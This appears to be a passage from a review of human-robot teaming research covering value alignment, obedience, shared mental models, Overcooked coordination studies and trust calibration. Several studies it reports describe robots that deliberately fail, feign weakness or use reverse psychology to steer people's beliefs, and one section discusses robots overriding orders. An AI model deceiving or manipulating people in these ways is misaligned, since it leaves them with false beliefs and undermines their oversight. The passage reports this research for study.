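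The scouts matched the commander's weights as early as a quarter of the way through the game, according to *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), published by BIGAI, a Beijing institute where some of the researchers work. The commanders could not read the scouts' weights accurately until about halfway. However, the commanders had been assigned their weights, and people acting on their own, vaguer priorities may give less consistent feedback.

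### What a refusal tells the robot

The searcher's robot faces an extra difficulty because it gives advice. People sometimes follow advice that they would not have chosen for themselves, so their behaviour says less about their priorities. Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, include this in the inference. In their model, the person simply follows the robot's recommendation with a probability equal to their current trust in it. Otherwise they choose for themselves, and choose to go in with probability:

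e^(−κ × loss of going in) / (e^(−κ × loss of going in) + e^(−κ × loss of waiting))

The rationality coefficient κ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost never make a mistake.

Suppose again that the searcher's weight is 0.8 or 0.4, with equal probability, and that the chance of a threat is 0.3. Let κ be 1, and let the searcher simply follow advice with probability 0.6. The robot, which has a weight of 0.5 of its own, advises going in unprotected. To refuse, the searcher must choose for themselves (probability 0.4) and then decide to wait. With a weight of 0.8, going in loses 2.4 and waiting loses 0.8, so they would decide to wait with probability 0.832. With a weight of 0.4, the losses are 1.2 and 2.4, and the probability is 0.232. This gives:

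P(refuse, if w = 0.8) = 0.4 × 0.832 = 0.333

P(refuse, if w = 0.4) = 0.4 × 0.232 = 0.093

The probabilities of compliance are what remains, 0.667 and 0.907. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief that the weight is 0.8 then changes from 0.50 to one of these:

after a refusal: 0.5 × 0.333 / (0.5 × 0.333 + 0.5 × 0.093) ≈ 0.78

after compliance: 0.5 × 0.667 / (0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.907) ≈ 0.42

Compliance changes the belief very little because trust explains it almost as well as a low weight on safety does. If the searcher never simply followed advice, one act of compliance would lower the belief to 0.18. With this much trust, it takes about five acts to lower it that far. A refusal changes the belief by the same amount at any level of trust, since the factor of 0.4 appears under both hypotheses and cancels out.

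After a refusal, the robot's average estimate of the weight is 0.71. If it adopts that figure, it will recommend waiting wherever the chance of a threat is above about 0.16. With its own weight of 0.5, it would recommend waiting only where that chance is above 0.4.

All this assumes that the searcher and the robot agree about the danger. Suppose a searcher with a weight of 0.4 has seen someone move behind a window and puts the chance of a threat at 0.8. Going in now loses 3.2 and waiting loses 2.4, so the searcher is likely to refuse to go in. The robot would mistake this refusal for general caution and become too cautious at later buildings. It should instead ask what the searcher saw.

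### When to disobey

A robot that takes orders from a searcher who can make mistakes has to decide what to do when an order contradicts everything it has learned. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should hand over control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches on manual driving by accident.

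In their model, a person gives an order at each step, and the robot either follows it or does what seems best given all the orders so far. They prove that if the robot's model is correct, acting on its average estimate of the person's reward does at least as well, on average, as blind obedience. The best robot obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. Its advantage over blind obedience comes from the earlier orders, which reveal a pattern that a mistaken order breaks. People who make more mistakes can gain more from such a robot in the long run, but the robot takes longer to learn what they want.

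These results depend on the robot's reward function including everything that the person might care about. Suppose the searcher orders an immediate entry because a neighbour has heard a child inside, but the robot's reward function includes only harm and time. The robot would infer that the searcher cares little about safety, or refuse the order. In simulations, robots that lacked relevant considerations disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with irrelevant considerations obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Designers who are unsure whether a consideration matters should therefore include it.

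Milli and colleagues also suggest that the robot check its model by obeying its first ten orders and testing whether it would have followed each one if that order were its only evidence. If it often would have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err towards obedience for now.

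### Experiments on adopting a person's values

The theory assumes that a person benefits when a robot adopts their priorities. Bhat, Shi and colleagues tested this in two experiments with students at the University of Michigan, 30 in the first and 24 in the second. In a task closely resembling the searcher's, a soldier in a simulated town searches 40 sites per mission, and a drone reports the chance of a threat at each. A robot then recommends either going in directly or sending for an armoured robot, which takes about 15 seconds. Meeting a threat without the armoured robot reduces health by five points. The participant decides, then rates their trust in the recommendations.

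Each participant completed three missions, one with each kind of robot. The non-learner assumed that the participant's weights matched its own. The non-adaptive learner estimated the participant's weights and used them to predict behaviour, but still based its recommendations on its own weights. The adaptive learner based its recommendations on the weights it had learned. In the first experiment, learning started from a good guess based on earlier participants from the same population. In the second, it started with every weight equally likely. An asterisk marks the rows in which the three robots differed significantly.

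| Measure | Starting belief | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0–1) | Informed | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| | Uninformed* | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed (of 40) | Informed | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| | Uninformed* | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1–7) | Informed* | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| | Uninformed* | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
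| Workload (0–100) | Informed | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
| | Uninformed* | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | Informed | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| | Uninformed | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With an uninformed start, the adaptive learner earned much more trust, and participants found working with it less frustrating. They also followed its advice more often, but this is weaker evidence of trust than it looks, because a robot that uses someone's own weights tends to recommend what they would have done anyway. For example, a searcher with a weight of 0.8 prefers to wait wherever the chance of a threat is above 0.1, so they would disagree with a robot whose weight is 0.5 at every building where that chance is between 0.1 and 0.4. Once the robot adopts their weight, those disagreements disappear, even if they trust it no more than before.

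The adaptive learner's gain also depends on how poorly the other two robots did. Its trust score was similar in both experiments, while theirs fell from above 0.7 to below 0.5. A smaller study by the same group, *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), suggests why. Its non-adaptive robots took their weights from the uninformed starting belief, which averages 0.5, but participants in this task tend to care more about health than time. If the 24-person experiment used the same weights, its result mostly shows how much trust a robot loses when its fixed priorities fit people badly. Adapting would help less if the designers had chosen those priorities well, as the first experiment showed.

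In that first experiment, people intended to rely less on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner, which Bhat, Shi and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that the adaptive learner had little left to learn, so its small adjustments only made it harder to predict, and teammates need to predict each other. It may also have learned noise. In the worked example, a searcher whose weight really is 0.4 still refuses about 9% of the time, and a single refusal pushes the robot's belief strongly towards 0.8, so a robot that starts with a good estimate can easily make it worse. The result may also be due to chance, because it was the only significant difference among seven measures, and seven independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 30% of the time.

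Other work by the same group supports the main finding but is not an independent replication. In the smaller study, with 12 students and an uninformed start, students also trusted the adaptive learner most. Data collection was still under way, so some of those students may be among the 24. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which mismatched weights reduced trust mainly when threats were common. Trust could also stay low when the weights matched, because the simulated people judged advice by how it turned out. If a cautious robot recommends waiting at buildings where the chance of a threat is 0.3, the wait will prove unnecessary seven times out of ten, even for a searcher who agrees with the policy. The same chapter cites separate work by Natarajan and others, in which people trusted self-driving cars more when the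 cars kept adapting to their preferred driving style.

Neither experiment found a significant gain in performance, a score that combined remaining health and time according to each participant's stated preferences. With an uninformed start, the adaptive learner's average score was about six points higher than the non-learner's, but scores varied too much between people to tell from 24 participants whether the difference was real. Participants may also have limited the effect of poor advice on their scores, since they made every decision and rejected the non-learner's advice at about 12 of the 40 sites. The Minecraft assistant, by contrast, placed blocks itself, so a better guess about the player's goal directly saved the player work.

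## Shared understanding of the task and of each other

A robot that has learned exactly how the searcher weighs safety against time can still get in the way, for example by scanning a wall the searcher has already checked or holding back a reading the searcher needs before opening the next door. To avoid this, the two need compatible beliefs about the task, the current situation and each other. Most of the concepts for describing such beliefs, and the main objection to those concepts, come from psychologists' work on human teams.

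### Shared mental models

A mental model is an internal picture of how a task, a machine or a teammate works, used to explain what is happening and predict what will happen next. Team members have a shared mental model to the extent that their pictures agree. According to Lyons and colleagues, it can cover the equipment, the task, the members and their interactions. The searcher and the robot might both know that the scanner reads poorly through wet brick, that every building needs a scan before anyone goes in, that the searcher slows down after an hour in protective gear, and that the robot moves on to the next building while the searcher is inside.

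Because of that last piece of knowledge, the searcher does not have to send the robot on from each building, and the robot does not have to say where it is going. Chen and colleagues give similar examples from aviation and military teams, whose members use shared models to anticipate handoffs and adapt under time pressure. In medical trauma teams, shared expectations about roles let specialists start work quickly and still change their approach when a case is unusual.

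*Are you with me?* (2026) cites work by Mathieu and others from 2000, in which teams with more similar mental models coordinated and performed better, particularly under time pressure. The National Academies report counts the accuracy of the models as a separate contributor to performance. Most of this research measured mental models after the task, with interviews, questionnaires or expert ratings. That makes cause and effect hard to separate, since team members may give similar accounts of a task partly because it went well.

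### Situation awareness and knowing who knows what

Mental models describe how things generally work, while situation awareness concerns what is going on now. Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving the relevant cues, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. At a damaged building, a searcher might perceive dust falling from a ceiling, comprehend that a beam is shifting, and project that the doorway will soon be blocked. An agent can be strong at one level and weak at another. A robot's camera may pick up the dust before the searcher does, even if the robot's software doesn't connect dust with a collapse.

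Team situation awareness, which some researchers use as a framework for all teamwork, is the members' shared understanding of current and coming events. Humans and autonomous agents must each understand the other. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* proposes that a pilot should understand an autonomous partner's limitations, current mode, intended actions and confidence. The partner needs usable models of the pilot's intentions, attention and workload. *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a study in which automatic monitoring for overload prompted team members to shift tasks among themselves. Team situation awareness also reduces how much teammates need to talk. If the robot can tell that the searcher is kneeling beside a casualty, it can send for a stretcher without waiting for a request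 and save its routine reports for later.

Transactive memory is a team's knowledge of who knows what. Suppose one person in a team of six needs a fact that only one of the other five has. Someone who asks around in random order will ask three people on average, while someone who knows who has the fact will ask one. Chen and colleagues give the example of software developers who each specialise in part of a system and know which colleague to consult about the rest. They also note that groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect what only one member knows, which a good transactive memory can help prevent. When the robot responds to a surprising refusal by asking what the searcher saw, it treats the searcher as the member who has that information.

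Shared mental models depend on overlap in what team members know, while transactive memory lets members specialise. Members therefore need a shared understanding of who is good at what, but they don't all need the same expertise. Agents make this understanding harder to keep up to date, since a software update can change what an agent is good at overnight.

### Whether team cognition lies in knowledge or in interaction

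So far, this section has described a team's understanding as knowledge that its members hold separately, in their heads or in an agent's memory. Cooke and colleagues (2013), in *Interactive team cognition*, argue instead that team cognition is an activity, not a property or product, that researchers should measure it at the level of the team, and that it cannot be separated from its context. On their view, a team thinks by passing information around, so researchers should assess how well it does this by recording who tells whom what, and when, instead of questioning the members one by one.

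The National Academies report describes an experiment in which two people and a synthetic teammate, a program that could communicate in restricted English, operated a remotely piloted aircraft. The program communicated successfully but did not anticipate what its teammates needed to know, so they had to ask for information, which delayed their work on targets. The people then adopted the program's habits, and coordination broke down across the whole team.

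Both views can explain the program's failure. A supporter of shared mental models would say that the program lacked an adequate model of its teammates' needs. The change in the people is more interesting, because they presumably still knew their own jobs. But this change would be evidence against the shared-knowledge view only if their coordination got worse while their knowledge of each other's needs stayed the same.

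Lindley and colleagues support their warning about shared information with a 2026 study in which giving agents background files about a project raised running costs without generally improving their success. They also cite a 2024 study in which language models produced fewer clarifications and acknowledgements than people do in conversation, and seemed to assume an understanding that nobody had established. Neither finding rules out that the agents simply had the wrong information or used it badly.

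An agent allows a cleaner test, because its designer can hold its knowledge fixed and change only when it speaks. Suppose two versions of the robot have the same readings and the same facts about the searcher, but one sends each reading before the searcher reaches the door and the other waits for a request. Afterwards, the researchers quiz the searchers on what they knew about the street and the robot. If teams whose robot sends readings unasked do better even where quiz scores are equal, matching knowledge cannot explain the difference, which supports the interactive view. If the advantage disappears among searchers with equal scores, sending readings early helped by improving what the searchers knew.

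### Why self-play fails with people

Shared understanding usually takes time to build, but many agents will have to work with people they have never met. Researchers call this zero-shot coordination, and they have mostly studied it with the cooking game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built the research version for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns each of them 20 points. In Coordination Ring, one of the game's five standard kitchens, players collide if they go round the central counter in opposite directions.

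At the time, the usual way to train a game-playing agent was self-play, in which it learns by playing with copies of itself. This had worked very well in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistakes can only help. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to show why cooperation is different. In the competitive one, the agent picks a move that guarantees it at least 3 points and gets it 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, the agent picks the move that leads to 8 points with a perfect partner, but only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

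Self-play agents also learn habits that go uncorrected because they train with copies of themselves. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while their human partner filled the bottom one. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, they would only go one way round and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

Carroll and colleagues responded by recording people playing together, training a model to imitate them, and then training an agent with that model as its partner. In a test with 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent, this agent outscored the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that real people worked out the self-play agents' habits and adapted to them, which the simulated partner could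 not do. Pairs of people also adapt to each other. In McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, their scores in Overcooked rose over successive games as they developed shared strategies.

Recording people is expensive, so Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent to work with people without using such recordings. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 self-play agents separately, so that they develop different habits. It saves a copy of each at the start, middle and end of training, so that the copies differ in skill. A new agent then learns to play with all of these copies. Because they no longer change, the new agent has to adapt to them. In a study with 114 people, this agent delivered more dishes on average than agents trained by self-play or with a model of human play, and people preferred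 it as a partner.

The new agent did much better because it had also trained with less skilled partners. With a simulated human, its team made 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with fully skilled partners. An agent trained only with experts has not learned how to respond when a partner stands still or leaves a plate in an odd place.

### Unfamiliar habits or unfamiliar situations

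Varied partners may help an agent only by exposing it to more situations, without teaching it anything about partners. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation in 2019 and thought it unlikely, but in *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that seeing too few situations accounts for much of the problem in the original game. They collected situations that arose when separately trained agents played together and used them as starting points for training. Each agent still practised only with copies of itself. The table gives average scores for ten agents in each condition.

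| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with a copy | Ordinary self-play, with a stranger | Varied starting points, with a copy | Varied starting points, with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

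In two kitchens, strangers already had no trouble. Varied starting points almost eliminated the gap in Forced Coordination, and raised the score with strangers by 102 and 81 points in the remaining two kitchens. The strangers were other programs, so the figures do not show how much of the difficulty with people has the same cause. They do suggest that a good score in the original Overcooked is weak evidence that an agent understands its partner.

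Gessler and colleagues therefore built Overcooked V2, in which players see different things and must sometimes work out how to communicate during the game. Varied starting points did not solve the problem there. In one kitchen modelled on the game in which Alice tells Bob about a cat or a dog, the agents' average score was 156 when paired with a copy of themselves and −17 when paired with a stranger.

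### Varying the kitchen as well as the partner

Carroll and colleagues also wondered whether self-play would work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens, because it might then need more general ways of cooperating. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens. The agent practised only with itself, but it scored higher with real people than agents trained with varied partners in a single kitchen, and people rated it as more cooperative.

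A simpler game shows why this can work. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and score by standing on different green squares. Ordinary self-play produces a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner that learned the opposite rule. If the squares and starting positions change every time, no such rule works for long. An agent trained with these changing layouts scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a grid it had never seen, where perfect play would score 0.955.

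Agents trained in varied kitchens can still have some arbitrary habits. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained several agents across many kitchens and found that they still behaved differently from each other in the same situation. They then trained a new agent across many kitchens, partnering it with versions of the first agents from early, middle and late in their training. In a task where both players had to choose the same one of two goals, agents trained only on varied environments scored about half as much as the new agent when both the partner and the goal locations were unfamiliar.

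Zhang and colleagues also tested the new agent with 73 people in two Overcooked kitchens it had not seen in training. It had the highest average score of the six types of agent the participants played with. They also rated it the most adaptable, and the least frustrating and obstructive.

During training, the agent also had to predict how the kitchen would look one step later, which depends partly on what its partner does. Zhang and colleagues could tell from the agent's internal state, with better than chance accuracy, whether a simulated partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, and their accuracy improved as the game went on. With human partners, the same estimate loosely matched the experience they reported. The agent also adjusted its behaviour to its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its last onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, but otherwise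 carried it to a pot that needed only one more, so that at least one soup got made. This amounts to a simple mental model of a teammate, although it captures general skill better than specific intentions.

Chirra and colleagues, who found that coding agents outdid older methods in Overcooked V2, also report tests on Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Human players often agree in advance on what hints will mean. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote policies that averaged 14.87 points with a bot that follows one such set of conventions. When it also had a written description of the conventions, its policies averaged 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. Part of a shared mental model can thus come from a document that both sides have read, without practicing together.

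More capable models are not necessarily more compatible partners. When Chirra and colleagues asked models for policies that would score well with copies of themselves, the stronger models' policies had larger gaps between their scores with copies and their scores with unfamiliar partners. The same models did better with unfamiliar partners when instructed to do so. The best current evidence on human partners still comes from studies such as Zhang and colleagues', which used smaller agents and simpler games.

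### The same agent at a human pace

Two partners can also agree on what to do and still get the timing wrong. In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) had people play Overcooked with an agent trained by self-play. In their first study, the agent made a decision at every frame. In the second, the same policy acted at intervals drawn from recordings of human players. After exclusions, 91 people played with the fast agent, 85 played with the slowed one, and 62 pairs of people played together for comparison. Everyone played 20 games.

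With the fast agent, people did more of every kind of work than their partner did. With the slowed agent, the roles were clearer. The agent concentrated on putting onions in pots, while people did more of the plating and delivering. A measure of how evenly the pair shared the work rose from 1.27 to 1.39.

Roessling and colleagues also divided the average score of the human-agent teams by that of pairs of people or pairs of agents, whichever was higher. A ratio above 1 would mean that mixing people and agents was worthwhile. The ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.75 when the agent was slowed, but this does not necessarily reflect better teamwork, because the pairs of agents in the comparison were slowed too. To use invented figures, if human-agent teams delivered six soups per game in both studies, while pairs of agents delivered 46 when fast and eight when slowed, the ratio would rise from 6/46 =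 0.13 to 6/8 = 0.75. Roessling and colleagues conclude that matching the pace did not improve overall team performance. Human-agent teams still did worse than pairs of people.

The change in roles is the stronger finding, and it comes close to the test that could distinguish the two views of team cognition, because the agent's policy stayed the same while the timing of its actions changed. But people may also have understood a slower agent better because they could follow its actions, so the result is compatible with both views. The agent had also trained only with partners as fast as itself, so at full speed, a human partner who seemed to stand still for many frames would have put it in unfamiliar situations, the same weakness that Gessler and colleagues found.

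### Showing people what the agent thinks they want

Zhang and colleagues' agent estimated its partner's skill without revealing the estimate. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested whether it helps people to see what an agent believes about them, which is one way that explanations might build a shared mental model. In the game, a person walks to one of several numbered stations, and an agent called the fetcher must work out which one and bring the right tool. The pair's score is the number of steps this takes.

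The fetcher begins with every station equally likely. Each time the person steps away from a station, it multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. It commits to a station once the probability passes 0.95. If two stations remain at 0.5 each, a step away from one of them raises the other to:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.952

A single clear step is therefore enough to settle the matter.

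The final sample of 279 people was split into three groups. One group never saw the fetcher's beliefs, one always saw which stations it still considered possible, and one could press a button to see those stations. Each person played four scenarios three times. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of steps (p = 0.965), time taken (p = 0.928), satisfaction (p = 0.11) or mental workload (p = 0.235).

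The claim in the paper's title that the display improved how people perceived the collaboration rests on participants' written comments. ChatGPT-4o sorted these into themes, and one of the researchers checked the result. Among people who saw no beliefs, 36% described being confused by the fetcher, while 49% of those who always saw them described deliberately trying to influence it. But 45% of the people with the button complained that the fetcher was inefficient or unresponsive. The satisfaction ratings did not differ, so the comments are weak evidence of a better experience, although Amitai and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which communicating intentions raised trust without improving performance.

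They suggest that reading the display may have briefly overloaded people at important moments, which an overall workload rating could miss. A simpler explanation is that most people already knew how to signal where they were going, since 65% across all three groups noticed that the fetcher's movements followed their own direction. A display of the agent's beliefs could be more useful when its behaviour does not already reveal them, as with a robot that stands still while it estimates the danger inside a building.

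## Trust and appropriate reliance

A searcher usually cannot check a robot's estimate of the danger inside a building before going in. Whether they act on the estimate depends partly on how much they trust the robot. In a 2004 review, Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers still widely use this definition.

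### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards the agent. Trustworthiness is a property of the agent, such as how often its estimates are right. Reliance is the person's behaviour, and includes following the agent's advice, delegating work to it and leaving its work unchecked. Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's reliability.

People can rely on an agent they do not trust. The National Academies report lists self-confidence, workload and task demands among the influences on reliance besides trust. A tired searcher may doubt the robot and still follow its advice, because inspecting the wall would take too much effort.

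Trust also rests on several beliefs. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's influential 1995 account distinguishes ability (whether the other party can do the job), benevolence (whether it means well) and integrity (whether it keeps to acceptable principles). *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, points out that an agent can produce excellent work and still exceed what the user authorised. When an agent sends an email, the user has to judge both whether the email is good and whether the agent should have sent it.

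People can learn little about an agent's goals from evidence of its ability, and a mistaken belief about those goals can be harmful. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes a person and a robot setting a table over two turns. Either can carry up to two plates in a turn, but they cannot carry at the same time. Each gains a point for every plate on the table at the end. For each turn spent carrying, the robot loses 0.2 times the square of the number of plates it carries, and the person loses 0.25 times the square of theirs.

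If the person knows the robot's costs, the robot carries all four plates. It earns 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, and the person earns 4. A person who does not know the costs may assume that the robot's behaviour reflects them. The robot then does better to carry one plate and stop, because the person concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two more. With three plates on the table, the robot earns 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and the person earns 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. A more suspicious person with good prior reason to think that carrying was easy for the robot would not be misled, and the robot would carry all four. More trust makes the person worse off here because the robot is capable but has a different objective.

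### How much trust a decision needs

Even when the goals match, more trust does not always lead to better decisions. Suppose the robot reports that a building is clear, and let q be the chance that the report is right. As before, an unprotected encounter with a threat costs 10 and waiting for protective equipment costs 4, and the searcher weighs harm and time equally. Going in is better when

10 × (1 − q) < 4, so q > 0.6.

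If the robot's reports are right 80% of the time, the searcher should go in. A searcher who thinks they are right 65% of the time will go in, and so will one who thinks 95%, so their miscalibration makes no difference here. If the equipment is closer, so that waiting carries a loss of only 1, the threshold rises to 0.9. The searcher who believes 65% then correctly waits, but the one who believes 95% still goes in, with an expected loss of 2 instead of 1.

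This helps explain why, according to the National Academies report, experiments have had conflicting results on whether better calibration improves a team's performance. Calibration also matters little when the person and the machine tend to fail on the same cases. If the scanner and the searcher both make errors on wet brick, choosing between their judgements will not help. Relying on a machine that does a job worse than the person can also make sense if it frees the person for something more important.

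### How trust changes with experience

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent a person's trust with a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. Each success by the robot adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. Expected trust is:

trust = α / (α + β)

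In an invented example, the searcher starts with both parameters at 2. A success is worth 1 and a failure is worth 3.

| Event | α | β | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Four successes | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| One failure | 6 | 5 | 0.55 |
| Nine more successes | 15 | 5 | 0.75 |

After the failure, the robot has succeeded four times out of five, but trust is only 0.55. It would take nine more successes to return trust to 0.75. This is partly because failures are weighted more heavily than successes, and partly because trust that is already high has more room to fall than to rise. Even if a failure had the same weight as a success, it would lower trust from 0.75 to 0.67, while another success would raise it only to 0.78.

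Single events matter less as experience accumulates. After 40 successes and 10 failures, trust is 0.57, and another failure lowers it by only 0.02. If the robot has a constant reliability r, trust eventually settles at:

r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

Here s and f are the amounts that a success and a failure add. With r = 0.8, s = 1 and f = 3, trust settles at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.57 and not at 0.8, however long the two work together. A searcher who used this figure as q would keep waiting at buildings where the threshold was 0.6, even though the robot's record justified going in. But a trust rating need not be an estimate of probability. In the experiment that supplied Guo and Yang's data, participants rated the drones' reliability separately from their trust in them. Someone could therefore know that the robot is right 80% of the time and still rate their trust at 0.57 because they worry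 about the other 20%.

The data came from 39 people who each steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats, and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang fitted the model using the other 38 people, that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. Most people weighed failures more heavily than successes. The model fitted some people poorly, including those whose trust repeatedly rose and fell. Four people reported almost no trust throughout.

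The model also requires a clear success or failure after each task, but the searcher's robot often cannot provide one. For example, sound advice to wait looks like a failure whenever the building turns out to be safe.

### Planning around a person's trust

A robot that can predict how its actions affect trust can use those predictions when it plans. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a planner for a robot arm that clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever the arm reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object themselves. The team earns 1 point if the arm clears a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. The team loses 4 points if the arm drops the can and 9 if it breaks the glass, but nothing if it drops a bottle. If the person steps in, the team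 earns nothing for that object.

The robot cannot observe trust directly, so it estimates it from how the task has gone and whether the person steps in. Chen and colleagues modeled how successes and failures change trust, and how trust affects the chance that a person steps in, using 222 people's reactions to videos of the robot arm. The planner then searches for the actions with the highest expected total score. It starts with the bottles, which people let the arm take even when they trust it little, and leaves the glass until last. A robot that ignored trust reached for the glass first, because the glass was worth the most.

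The arm never failed in the experiments, so every intervention lost points. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher, both among 201 people online and among 20 who worked with a real arm. Online, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. The two groups did not differ significantly in how average trust developed. The trust-aware robot's teams seem to have scored higher mainly because it attempted the risky objects after trust had risen.

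Chen and colleagues also computed a policy to maximise the team's score for an arm that breaks the glass nine times out of ten and can fail on purpose. Under this policy, the arm reaches for the can first. If the person does not step in, it infers that they trust it too much and deliberately drops the bottles so that they will take the glass themselves. Under a policy that maximises trust, the arm reaches for the glass at the start, when the person is most likely to step in and so would not see it fail. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the trust-maximising policy averaged −1.65 points, compared with −1.36 for the score-maximising policy.

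The deliberate failures give the person a false belief about the bottles, which leads to a better decision about the glass. The robot uses them because the model represents trust as a single number and the arm cannot speak. A robot that could speak could warn the person that it often breaks glasses. Mirsky and colleagues similarly suggest that language agents could base their statements of confidence on evidence from the task and on their past performance. They would judge such an agent by whether people delegate, check and intervene appropriately, and not by user approval alone.

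A shared reward does not prevent manipulation. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulated a search of 15 sites in which a robot recommends whether a person should put on protective gear. It compared two assumptions about people who distrust the robot. In the first, they ignore its advice and use their own judgement. In the second, they do the opposite of what it recommends. Under the second assumption, a robot whose only goal was the mission lowered already low trust further, then recommended the opposite of what it wanted because the person would reliably do the reverse.

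When trust started at 0.33, it ended at 0.22 on average and the mission score was −768. Guo and colleagues then added a bonus, largest early in the mission, for recommendations that proved right. This raised final trust to 0.35 but lowered the score to −833. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus made almost no difference to the score. Even with the bonus, the robot goes back to manipulation at the last site, where it has no future trust to earn.

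Manipulation can also backfire. When trust started low and the simulated people ignored the robot, a robot that expected them to do the opposite scored −809, compared with −711 for one that expected to be ignored. The study had no human participants, so it does not show how often people who distrust a robot do the opposite of what it recommends.

### Repairing trust, or needing less of it

After a visible mistake, a robot can try to win back trust with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise, but experiments on these methods have given mixed results. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) reports that apologies work better soon after the mistake, explanations work less well when the mistake is severe, and no method has proved best overall. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) cites an experiment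 by Esterwood and Robert in which none of the four methods fully restored people's view of a robot after it had let them down three times.

Successful trust repair can also leave people worse informed. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), people chose whether to send out a delivery robot alone or control it by hand while they did a second task. Long explanations were best at restoring trust after a failure, but denial was best at preventing trust from falling. If the robot did fail, a convincing denial leaves people with more trust than the robot's record supports.

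Webb and Hunt propose aiming for trust that is merely sufficient for the task, which they call "satisficing" trust. A team can raise trust, or lower it when the robot's abilities no longer suit the task, for example by warning people about the robot's limits. The team can also reduce the trust the task requires by giving people more control. For the searcher, the required trust is the threshold on q, which rose from 0.6 to 0.9 when the equipment came closer. Instead of being persuaded to trust the robot more, a searcher whose trust is 0.75 could take over the camera and look inside for themselves, which makes the decision depend less on the robot's judgement.

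Webb and Hunt propose that teams agree in advance when control should pass between people and robots. A person would take over an unreliable drone near civilians, while a slow rover could map an empty building alone. No matter how well the robot had performed, people would also make morally difficult choices, such as whether to interrupt a mission to help a civilian.

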